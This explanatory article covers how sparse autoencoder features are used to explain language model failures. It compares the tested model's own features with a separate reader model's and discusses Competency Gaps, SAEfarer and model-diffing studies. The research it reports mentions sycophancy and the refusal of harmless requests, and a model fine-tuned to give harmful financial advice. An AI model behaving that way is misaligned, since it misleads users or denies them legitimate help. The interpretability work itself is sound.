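# Whose activations to decompose when explaining language model failures

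## What is decomposed when failures are explained with sparse autoencoder features?

Explaining a language model's failures usually means finding what the prompts it fails on have in common. For example, a model might answer most word problems correctly but fail on many that contain a negation. An analyst can spot this by reading fifty failed prompts, but reading them all is impractical when there are tens of thousands. Sorting prompts by a list of properties written in advance only finds properties somebody thought of. Another approach is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal state into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as French text or a legal citation. If a feature is active more often on failed prompts than on the others, what it responds to is a candidate explanation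 for the failures.

A sparse autoencoder decomposes a model's activations into features, so the analyst has to choose which model's activations to use. They can come from the *tested model*, the language model whose failures need explaining, or from a *reader model*, a second language model that processes the same text only so that the analyst can inspect its activations. Either choice produces a list of labelled features, and the two lists may look similar, but they support different conclusions.

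### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. These vectors are the model's activations. In a transformer, the standard architecture, each layer takes in a token's vector and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream and often attach sparse autoencoders to it.

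Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so the activations on a token reflect only that token and the text before it. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences, "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations on "bar" cannot reflect which meaning applies, because the words that determine it come later.

Single numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, since each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, start from a proposed reason for this, called superposition: a model has more things to represent than it has dimensions, so it stores them along overlapping directions. That works as long as only a few are present at once. An SAE tries to undo the packing. It has an encoder,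 which turns an activation vector $x$ into feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $z$ is much longer than $x$, with one entry for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. Each feature also has a direction of its own in $W_{dec}$, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the few active features, plus a constant. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

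$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for.

Later designs mostly change how the autoencoder sets feature activations to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any activation below it, while TopK keeps only the $k$ largest activations. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which uses both kinds, puts the number of active features in the hundreds, out of dictionaries of 10,000 to 100,000.

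An SAE is trained on the activations of one model, usually at one layer. Its dictionary therefore describes that model's internal state, but only partly, because the reconstruction is never perfect.

### How a feature gets its label

A trained feature is a numbered direction without a name. To label it, researchers collect text that activates it and ask a language model what the examples share. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. The labelling model gets ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and writes a short description of the difference. They worked with a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 61,521 already had labels.

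A label is a guess about the feature that researchers can score. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model use each label to predict the feature's activation on fresh text, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. For the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with some weaker activity on names).

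Feature labels can also mislead a failure analysis. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian concepts with an AUROC of 0.989, although its label was about names of researchers and scientific authors. (AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Another feature, labelled as mentions of living rooms, reached 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it tracked the English expression and did not respond to the French one at all.

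A second style of label describes what a feature does to the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a version in which the labelling model is given only the next tokens that became more likely after an intervention. Most failure searches use ordinary labels, which are written from input text.

### The search for features that go with failure

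With a labelled dictionary in hand, the common procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the tested model on a set of prompts and mark each output as failed or correct.
2. Run the same prompts through a model that has an SAE, and save the activations at the SAE's layer.
3. Encode the activations on every token into feature activations.
4. Pool over tokens, so that each prompt has one number per feature.
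5. Rank the features by how strongly they go with failure.
6. Turn the best ones into hypotheses in words.
7. Test the hypotheses on prompts that played no part in the ranking.

How activations are pooled across a prompt's tokens affects which features the ranking can pick up. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) takes the mean, so that long prompts do not dominate the statistics merely by being long. But the mean can hide a single decisive word. If a negation feature has an activation of 8 on one "not" in a 200-token prompt and zero elsewhere, its maximum is 8 and its mean is 0.04. With the maximum, a longer prompt gives every feature more chances to be active, so if long prompts also fail more often, many unrelated features will seem related to failure.

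A third option is to use only the last token, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in most of their experiments. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on SAE features and compared them with probes trained on undecomposed activations. The SAE probes outperformed the baseline probes on 2.2% of datasets with last-token features and on 19.6% with features max-pooled across tokens. The second figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline probes could also use several tokens.

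Analysts have ranked features by differences in mean activation, differences in frequency, correlations and sparse regression. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) applies the procedure directly to wrong answers. It cuts models' written reasoning into chunks of up to 400 words, trains an SAE on numerical representations of the chunks, and keeps the 20 features whose activation correlates most strongly, in either direction, with a correct final answer. GPT-4o then labels the features. Because the text is the model's own reasoning, these features can describe the failure as it happens, whereas a search over prompts alone finds properties present before the model responds.

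Ranking tens of thousands of features also produces false leads. With 65,536 unrelated features and the usual 5% significance threshold, over 3,000 would pass by chance. It helps that the dictionary exists before anyone looks at the failures. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats the dictionary as a list of hypotheses fixed in advance, which the analyst can test formally. Confounding is a separate problem, and *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses it by selecting features after allowing for variables that the researcher names. In a failure search, prompt length would be an obvious variable to include.

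The step from feature to words can lose the finding altogether. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, worked out how much. Let $Z$ mark whether the feature is active on a prompt, $\hat{Z}$ whether the prompt has the property named in the label, and $Y$ whether the tested model failed. The separation score $S(Z)$ is the difference in failure rate between prompts with and without the active feature, and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same difference for the property in words. They prove that

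$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{recall}, \text{precision}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}$$

Here, recall is how often the property is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the property is present. For example, if a feature is active on 10% of prompts, and the failure rate is 40% on those prompts and 15% on the rest, $S(Z)$ is 0.25. If recall and precision are both 90%, $\delta$ is about 0.11, and the failure rates of prompts with and without the named property must differ by at least 14 percentage points. If both are 70%, $\delta$ is 0.33 and no difference is guaranteed.

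The remaining step is to test the hypothesis on new prompts. A language model can judge which prompts have the property, and the analyst then compares failure rates between prompts with and without it. Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on three datasets of headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews. They found that 45 of their 60 hypotheses were significant, compared with at most 24 for any other method they tried. None of these datasets concerns model failures, so the result supports the search procedure in general but provides little evidence of how often it would succeed on a benchmark.

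New prompts should also come from a different dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 and was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space, so held-out examples from the same dataset would have shown the same pattern.

The choice of model arises at step 2. Bohacek and colleagues mainly use the tested model's own features, which come from an SAE applied to its activations. Jiang and colleagues use reader features, which come from a single reader model whose SAE is used for text from any source. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* is also a reader-style analysis, because its representations come from a separate text-embedding model. With reader features, the ranking depends on the tested model only through the column of failure marks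 from step 1, at least when the text consists of prompts alone.

### Two claims behind one label

Suppose the top feature is labeled "contains a negation", and the analyst reports that the model fails on negation. This can mean that the model fails more often on prompts with a negation than on prompts without one. That is a claim about text and outcomes, and testing the model on new prompts can settle it. Its truth doesn't depend on which model the activations came from, because they were needed only to identify the property.

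The same sentence can also mean that something about negation happens inside the tested model when it fails. Reader features cannot establish this because a different network computed them. They show that the text has a property the reader model responds to. The tested model's own features come closer to establishing it because they record that model's state on the prompts it got wrong. But the ranking in step 5 still shows only a correlation. A negation feature will probably be active on most prompts that contain a negation, including those the model answers correctly, and later layers may not use it even when it is active.

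Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, made a similar distinction for labels on single neurons. A label is correct on the observational reading if the neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to a concept, and correct on the intervention reading if the neuron mediates the concept's causal effect. They tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect that the labels implied. SAE features generally get better labels than raw neurons in an old model like this one, but a good score on the observational reading still doesn't show that a label is correct on the intervention reading.

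The evidence should match the claim. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about prediction be supported by performance on held-out data against a relevant baseline, and ideally by checks for confounding. For claims about a feature's role in the model's computation, they consider co-occurrence weak evidence. They ask for a targeted intervention that has the predicted effect, followed by controls for reconstruction error and alternative pathways.

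### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have a mixed reputation, so an analyst might ask why they should be used to explain failures. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) attributes the bad results to tasks where the researcher names the concept beforehand, and the good results to tasks where the goal is to find an "unknown" concept, meaning one that the researcher could not have named in advance as the answer, though it may otherwise be familiar.

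The negative results are well supported. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes on SAE features would improve on a set of ordinary probes across 113 classification tasks, and found no consistent gain, whether data were plentiful, scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Probes on undecomposed activations also outperformed SAEs there, and the team cut back its basic SAE research.

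In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts on two Gemma models. SAE features chosen by their labels detected the concepts with a mean AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for directions computed from the difference between average activations with and without each concept. When used for steering, or pushing a model's output towards a concept, SAE features scored 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

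Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to information loss, since features are computed from the activations and reconstruct them imperfectly, leaving a classifier trained on features with less information. Information loss is probably only part of the explanation. When Wu and colleagues chose the feature using labelled examples instead of its written label, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen report something similar for steering. When they labelled features using tagged forum posts, SAEs came close to a standard fine-tuning method on the same benchmark but remained behind prompting. Much of the weakness therefore seems to come from the labels. This is fairly good news for failure searches, which select features by their association with outcomes before anyone reads the labels.

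As examples of discovery, Peng and colleagues cite the hypotheses about headlines and speeches, and work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a model writes a rhyming couplet. Just after the first line, which ended in "it", a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the model then ended the second line with "rabbit". The headline study used text embeddings to make claims about text, which could be checked against new text. The rhyming study used the model's own features to make a claim about its internal planning, which the researchers supported with interventions. Both studies do count as discovery, but only the rhyming study provides evidence about how a particular language model arrived at its output.

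They also argue that unreliable features are acceptable in discovery, because the analyst then checks each proposed concept against data, whereas in detection every error of the feature is an error in the result. Consistent with this, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a supervised probe when the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable vocabulary of features would help with discovery.

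However, this tolerance covers only false leads, which testing on new prompts will expose. If the dictionary has no feature for a property, the search can't find that property and it never gets tested. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, and dictionaries may lack a great many features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known underlying features, and SAEs recovered 9% of them. It is hard to say how far that figure carries over to language models, where nobody knows the true list of features. Still, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the failures have nothing in common.

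## How are failures traced to the tested model's own features?

Competency Gaps, which Bohacek and colleagues published in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, searches for a tested model's failures using the model's own features. The method needs a model, an SAE for that model and some benchmarks with scored answers. Each SAE feature gets a performance score, and features with low scores are candidate weak areas, or "model gaps". The same activations also reveal "benchmark gaps", which are features that a benchmark hardly activates, not failures of the model. For example, the researchers noticed that certain pairs of history features were almost never active together on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They searched the exam for questions on the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis and found none.

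### How a feature gets its score

The first step averages the activation of a feature $c$ over the $T_i$ tokens of prompt $i$:

$$a_{i,c} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{j=1}^{T_i} \mathrm{SAE}(x_{i,j},\,c)$$

Let $s_i$ be the model's result on that prompt, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The feature's score on a benchmark $b$ is the average result, with each prompt weighted by how active the feature is on it:

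$$\chi^{(b,c)}_{\text{model}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} a_{i,c}\, s_i}{\sum_{i \in b} a_{i,c}}$$

A feature that is never active on a benchmark has no score there, because the formula would divide zero by zero. The last step averages over the set $B_c$ of benchmarks where the feature does have a score:

$$X^{(c)}_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{b \in B_c} \chi^{(b,c)}_{\text{model}}$$

The feature counts as a model gap if $X^{(c)}_{\text{model}}$ is below a cut-off.

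Here is the calculation for an imaginary feature that responds to lengths of time, on a benchmark of five prompts:

| Prompt | Tokens | Total activation | Mean activation $a$ | Result $s$ | $a \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.0 | | 0.3 |

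The feature's score is 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30, below the model's plain accuracy of 0.60 on the five prompts, so the model does worse where the feature is active. If the feature scored 0.70 on a second benchmark, its overall score would be 0.50.

Prompt 1 has 60% of the weight in this example, partly because it is short. Without it, the score would be 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, and the feature would look like a strength. If the same total activation were spread over 60 tokens, the prompt's mean would be 0.2 and the score 0.50. The last step can have a similar effect, since a benchmark with three relevant prompts counts as much as one with three thousand.

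### What the search found

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their ten main benchmarks cover areas such as mathematics, logic, factual questions and social bias. They focus on Llama 3.1 8B, using a ready-made SAE with about 65,000 features. Running an SAE at one layer typically adds a few percent to the computation needed to run a model of this size, so the search takes little extra computation for anyone who already has the SAE and was already going to run the benchmarks.

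Llama's best features had labels about programming, handling data and being helpful. Its worst included features for politely refusing inappropriate requests and for keeping professional boundaries. Bohacek and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, models' tendency to please the user, and suspect that training models to follow instructions is partly responsible. Features for historical dates, cooking times, palindrome-checking code and the addition sign also scored badly, which fits earlier reports that language models struggle with time, spelling and arithmetic. Bohacek and colleagues describe a group of features about intuitive understanding as new, and illustrate it with two benchmark questions that Llama got wrong.

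The scores alone don't support the sycophancy interpretation. If a refusal feature is active on a prompt, the prompt probably resembles text that calls for a refusal. A low score then means that the model did badly on such prompts, but it may have complied with a harmful request, refused a harmless one or picked the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. An analyst would have to read the responses to find out which.

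A benchmark's name doesn't reliably show why a model scores low on it. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, compared the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks and estimated two underlying abilities, general reasoning and safety. One of the benchmarks was BBQ, a test of social stereotyping that is also among the ten Competency Gaps benchmarks. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. A low score for a feature about stereotypes could therefore be mostly a reasoning problem.

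The other models gave partly similar results. Features for words about time were again among the worst for Qwen3-4B. The DeepSeek-trained model did well on features for variables, mathematical typesetting and the word "Alternatively" at the start of a new line of reasoning, but badly on those for multi-digit numbers and boxed numerical answers. Bohacek and colleagues say this pattern suggests that the model handles the form of mathematical reasoning better than its substance.

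They also followed up one lead with new prompts. A Qwen3-4B feature labelled "Foreign languages, names" had a low score, so they wrote a logic puzzle with two unnamed characters and a second version that named them Omar and Mahmoud. Over ten runs each, the model solved the first version 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time. This is the right kind of test for a claim about an input property, but it is small. If the names made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The test also used only one puzzle and had no version with names such as John and Peter, so the drop could come from having names at all.

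### Why use the tested model's own SAE?

Researchers can find a model's weak areas without using its activations. EvalTree, a method by Zeng and colleagues, has a language model describe the skill each benchmark question requires, embeds the descriptions with a separate model, and groups similar ones into a tree. It then looks for branches where accuracy is low. Bohacek and colleagues object that gaps described through outside embeddings may not reflect anything the tested model represents. The embedding model may place two kinds of question far apart even if the tested model treats them alike. A feature from an SAE trained on the tested model is at least a direction in that model's activations. Bohacek and colleagues therefore interpret a model gap as a concept that the model represents in a flawed or partial way and cannot apply effectively.

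The two methods gave different results on the DeepSeek-trained model. The weak areas EvalTree found on MATH, a set of competition problems, included the properties of polynomial roots, operations on vectors and matrices, and systems of linear equations. The weakest of the model's own features were boxed numerical answers, multi-digit numbers and blocks of C# code. A teacher would find the first list easier to use, but a list of mathematical skills would probably not include multi-digit numbers. If the model goes wrong on those, the second list is closer to the problem.

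Still, a low score is only a correlation, and it doesn't establish that the model's representation is flawed. The model may represent a date correctly and then get the subtraction wrong. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention such as ablation, which removes a feature's contribution and runs the model again. The choice of SAE may also matter less than the argument implies. When Bohacek and colleagues repeated the Llama analysis with the activations and SAE of Gemma 2 2B, they found broadly similar weak areas, though they still expect a large dictionary made for the tested model to be more precise.

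### How stable are the scores?

Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the prompts from every benchmark. The standard deviation of the performance scores was 0.014 for Llama and 0.012 for Gemma, so the scores don't depend much on which prompts the benchmarks contain, at least for typical features.

Rare features could be much less stable than this figure suggests. If a score rests on two prompts, a 20% cut removes at least one of them in about 36% of runs, but this may not affect a summary over thousands of features. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) shows what can happen with few items. It tested how well AI tutors notice faulty reasoning behind a student's correct answer. Procedural questions seemed far more likely than conceptual ones to cause misses, with an odds ratio of 5.6, but removing two question types brought the ratio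 down to 1.0. One precaution is to require a minimum amount of data. In their tables of the best and worst features for the three models other than Llama and Gemma, Bohacek and colleagues included only features active in at least five benchmarks and on at least 50 prompts.

A second robustness test is less informative. Removing the 100 prompts most closely tied to Llama's worst features raised the median score by 1.3%, and removing the 100 most closely tied to its best features lowered it by 0.6%. Scores are weighted averages of results, so removing failures should raise them and removing successes should lower them, whether or not the features are meaningful.

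Competency Gaps also compares its results with those of existing tools, but the agreement is weak evidence for its method, which flags nearly every category and so would match almost any list of weaknesses. AutoDetect, which writes its own test questions, sorts skills into 116 categories and found Llama weak in 43 of them. Competency Gaps flagged 42 of those 43, and also all of the other 73. For Gemma, it flagged all 116. In the comparison with garak, a security-testing tool, it flagged 9 of 11 categories for Llama and all 11 for Gemma.

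This happens partly because each category corresponds to several features, and a category can count as weak even when some of its features don't. The cut-off is also loose, flagging over 8,000 features for Llama and over 10,000 of the about 16,000 in Gemma's dictionary. An analyst would do better to start with the lowest-scoring features than to treat every feature below the cut-off as a finding.

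### Hard questions look like weak spots

The score's biggest problem is that it doesn't adjust for difficulty. Gemma 2 2B solved 5.3% of the MATH problems and Mistral 7B solved 7.7%. A feature that was equally active on every MATH problem, and nowhere else, would score 0.053 for Gemma even if it had nothing to do with the failures. One of Llama's lowest-scoring features concerns the notation for derivatives. Llama solved 42.7% of the MATH problems, so that feature's low score may reflect trouble with derivatives, or only that derivatives come up in a hard benchmark.

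*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) tries to explain why some questions are hard in general. A single model's errors reflect both a question's difficulty and that model's own weaknesses, so the paper infers difficulty from the responses of many models. A failure analysis can subtract this estimate of difficulty to focus on the tested model's own weaknesses.

A simple way to do this appears in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), which scores each question by the share of other models that answer it correctly. The tested model is left out so that its own errors don't define the difficulty. Suppose that four other models tried the five prompts from the earlier example, and that the shares who answered correctly were 0.25, 0.75, 0.5, 1 and 1. Their average accuracy is 0.70. Weighted by the feature's activation, it is

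$$0.6 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.45$$

Where the feature is active, accuracy falls by 0.30 for the tested model and by 0.25 for the other models, so only 0.05 of the drop is specific to the tested model. On these numbers, most of the apparent weakness with lengths of time comes from the questions rather than the model.

This correction is rough with so few models. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the correlation between two models' results on the same questions ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, so models agree only moderately on which questions are hard. Ai2 instead estimates difficulty from 100 models. Its method correctly predicted whether a model would get an unseen question right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a baseline that used only the model's overall benchmark score. The method used no activations, and a feature-based explanation should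 be able to improve on its predictions. All 100 models were released by March 2025, so the difficulty estimates suit an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B better than one of a current model.

Whether to correct for difficulty depends on the analyst's goal. Someone deciding which requests to route to a stronger model needs to know where the tested model fails, even if other models fail there too. Someone trying to fix a peculiarity of the tested model's training needs the correction.

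A question with a wrong answer key also lowers the scores of the features active on it, because correct responses count as failures. To find faulty questions, *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) flags those with unusual response statistics for expert review. Across nine popular benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions were problematic. It would make sense to check the prompts behind a low-scoring feature this way before drawing conclusions about the model.

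### When the label points to the wrong weakness

One of Llama 3.1 8B's worst features is labeled "Image contrast adjustments in photo editing and computer vision". Bohacek and colleagues looked at the text that activated such features and found image-editing metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials. The label was about right on the topic, but reading it as the name of a skill would be a mistake, because the model processes only text and so cannot be failing to adjust images.

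Other labels name the wrong trigger. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose existing label was third-person singular verbs. New text written to match that label did not activate the feature, and its real trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. If this feature had a low score, an analyst relying on the label would write tests of verb agreement. In an audit of GPT-2 small, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) found a feature that tracked failure almost perfectly because it was active on a homonym of the word its label suggested.

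An accurate label can also fail to identify a feature, because many features may fit one description, as *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out. Gemma's dictionary has three features labelled as repeated phrases, repeated sequences and repeated elements. If one of them scores 0.2 and another 0.6, the labels don't explain the difference, and a test on new prompts with repetition won't separate the two features.

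A feature can also be inactive on some examples of the concept it seems to track. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which this happens because another feature is active on those examples instead. If a date feature has such exceptions, its score leaves out some of the prompts that contain dates, and the analyst could not tell this from the label.

The highlighted prompts are therefore more trustworthy than the label. Reading them takes a few minutes per feature, which is feasible for the twenty worst features but not for 8,000.

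### Errors of a news classifier

A second, smaller case uses counts instead of weighted averages. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, an interactive tool for models that sort text into classes. Their example is a language model that assigns news articles to World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They trained an SAE on the model's activations, with 6,144 features, exactly eight of which can be active on any token.

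For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles in which at least one token activates it and builds a confusion matrix, a table of predicted classes against true ones. The user then picks a type of error, such as "predicted Business, actually Sci/Tech", and ranks the features by the percentage of their articles on which the model made that error. One feature stood out for this example. This ranking is more specific than a Competency Gaps score, which records how often the model failed but not what it answered.

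A drawback of SAEfarer's error rate is that it counts weak and strong activations equally. In the five-prompt example, the feature is active on four prompts and the model failed on two of them, so SAEfarer would report an error rate of 50%. The Competency Gaps weights give 70%, because the feature was most active on a failure. Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature whose highest activations were all on nuclear weapons, while its lower ones were on international conflict more broadly. Another responded to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to someone being "shuttled" somewhere. When such weak cases count fully, the error rate may not reflect how often the model fails on the concept in the feature's label. For image classifiers, *FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) avoids hand-made rankings by training the SAE itself to help predict errors.

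Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried SAEfarer for half an hour each. They found the rankings helpful, but one doubted the quality of the SAE, and several features had no clear meaning. Some participants also found features with high error rates where the errors seemed reasonable. An article about a technology company's profits, for instance, could belong under either Business or Sci/Tech. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they could not tell whether the model had misclassified the article or its label was wrong.

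## How can a separate model's features describe the same failures?

Competency Gaps and SAEfarer both need the tested model's activations and an SAE trained on them, which are unavailable for most commercial models. With a reader model, the analyst needs only the text and a record of which outputs failed, and can use the same reader for any number of tested models. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues published a general toolkit that uses a reader model to compare datasets and model behaviours, but they did not use it to separate failed prompts from correct ones. The same steps work for failures with few changes, but the results need more careful interpretation.

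### Comparing two sets of documents

Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE that the company Goodfire trained on the model's layer-50 activations from chatbot conversations. On average, about 121 of the SAE's 65,536 features are active on each token, according to a blog post by Nick and Lily, the two lead authors, about an earlier version of the work. Goodfire's interface accepts at most 2,048 tokens, and the company removed many features for harmful content, so this SAE is a poor choice for some failures.

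The reader model processes each document, and the analyst keeps each feature's highest activation on any token. A feature counts as present in the document if that maximum is above zero. Nick and Lily chose the maximum because they cared about how strongly a property appears anywhere in a document, rather than on average. They did not study the alternatives closely.

For two sets of documents, $A$ and $B$, the score of feature $c$ is the difference in how often it is present:

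$$d_c = \frac{|\{i \in A : a_{i,c} > 0\}|}{|A|} - \frac{|\{i \in B : a_{i,c} > 0\}|}{|B|}$$

Here, $a_{i,c}$ is the feature's maximum activation in document $i$. To find features peculiar to one dataset among many, Jiang and colleagues take each feature's frequency in that dataset and subtract its highest frequency in any of the others. If a feature is present in 60% of one model's responses and in 25%, 30% and 40% of three other models' responses, it scores 20 percentage points.

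The remaining steps turn features into claims about text. The method selects up to 200 features with the largest differences, all at least 3 points, and relabels them using documents from the data being studied. A language model merges the new labels into at most ten hypotheses, and a language model judge then checks every document for the property each hypothesis describes. The reported frequencies come from the judge, so a bad feature can waste a hypothesis but does not distort the final numbers. The threshold for a valid hypothesis is low, since the judged frequencies only have to differ by more than one point, or about ten responses in a thousand.

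### Recovering known differences

Jiang and colleagues first tried the procedure on differences they already knew. They compared ordinary chatbot answers with answers in 13 other tones, such as casual or imaginative. They also compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from other genres. GPT-5 rated how well the top five features matched the known difference, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated meaning.

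The reader's features averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres. A simple baseline, in which GPT-5 read both sets and described the main difference, scored 0.78 and 0.90. The features recover known differences reasonably well, but on this evidence no better than asking a language model does.

These ratings may slightly understate how well the features describe the text. For the "organized" tone, the top feature concerned transitions between questions and answers in educational content, which GPT-5 rated as only related. But the instruction for that tone told the model to answer in the style of an FAQ, so the feature described the text more accurately than the tone's name did.

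### What the reader found about Grok-4, and at what cost

The main demonstration compares the responses of ten leading models to the same 1,000 chat prompts. Grok-4 asked users for more context or details 46 percentage points more often than any of the other nine. In one example, the user described eggs going in and out of a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that nobody had mentioned a basket and answered several possible versions of the question. It also ended its responses with an offer of further help far more often than the others.

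Two baselines used a language model to list the differences between responses to the same prompt. One baseline then summarised the lists, and the other clustered them. The clustering baseline also found that Grok-4 offers further help, with almost the same gap. Its closest hypothesis about ambiguity was vaguer and had a gap of only 18 points.

The reader used fewer tokens in all three of their comparisons:

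| Comparison | Reader features | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three leading models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the analyst can reuse a response's features in every comparison, while the baselines must reprocess the response each time. A search for one model's failures usually involves a single comparison, so a saving of about half is a better guess. Token counts also don't translate directly into cost, because prices per token may differ between the Gemini model used for the baselines and Llama 3.3 70B, which processed 6.3 million of the reader's tokens in the last row. A smaller reader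 could be enough for some data. Jiang and colleagues found that an 8B Llama's features identified properties about as accurately as the larger model's on biology abstracts and general text, but less accurately on chat responses.

The quality advantage is in doubt. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model baseline in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* and compared it with a modified version of the reader procedure on 500 held-out prompts. Across three pairs of models, the two methods produced hypotheses that held about equally often and identified the right model about equally reliably.

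They also criticise the difference in frequency as a measure of quality, because it mixes how often a property appears with how reliably it points to one model. They tested a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the prompts but was right every time. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time would have the same net difference but be close to useless.

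The two methods tend to describe a difference at different levels. When a newer preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method reported tables, while the reader's features led to a hypothesis about pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. Either method could be better for explaining failures. The reader's features could reveal a stray formatting character that causes a failure and that an analyst may well overlook, but a list of punctuation marks would not help when the problem is that the answers are too short.

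### "I hope it is correct"

The Tulu-3 case goes further by ending with an experiment on the model. Tulu-3 is an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of prompts and responses. A model can learn accidental associations from such data, and Jiang and colleagues searched a sample of 10,000 pairs for them.

They looked for a feature of the prompt and a feature of the response that occur together more often than chance would predict. Their measure is normalised pointwise mutual information:

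$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose a mathematics feature is present in 20% of prompts, a feature for hope in 10% of responses, and both in 9% of prompt-response pairs. If the features were independent, they would occur together in 2% of pairs, so the measure is $\log 4.5 / (-\log 0.09) \approx 0.62$. The search favours features with dissimilar labels, because a link between "dog" and "pet" is unsurprising.

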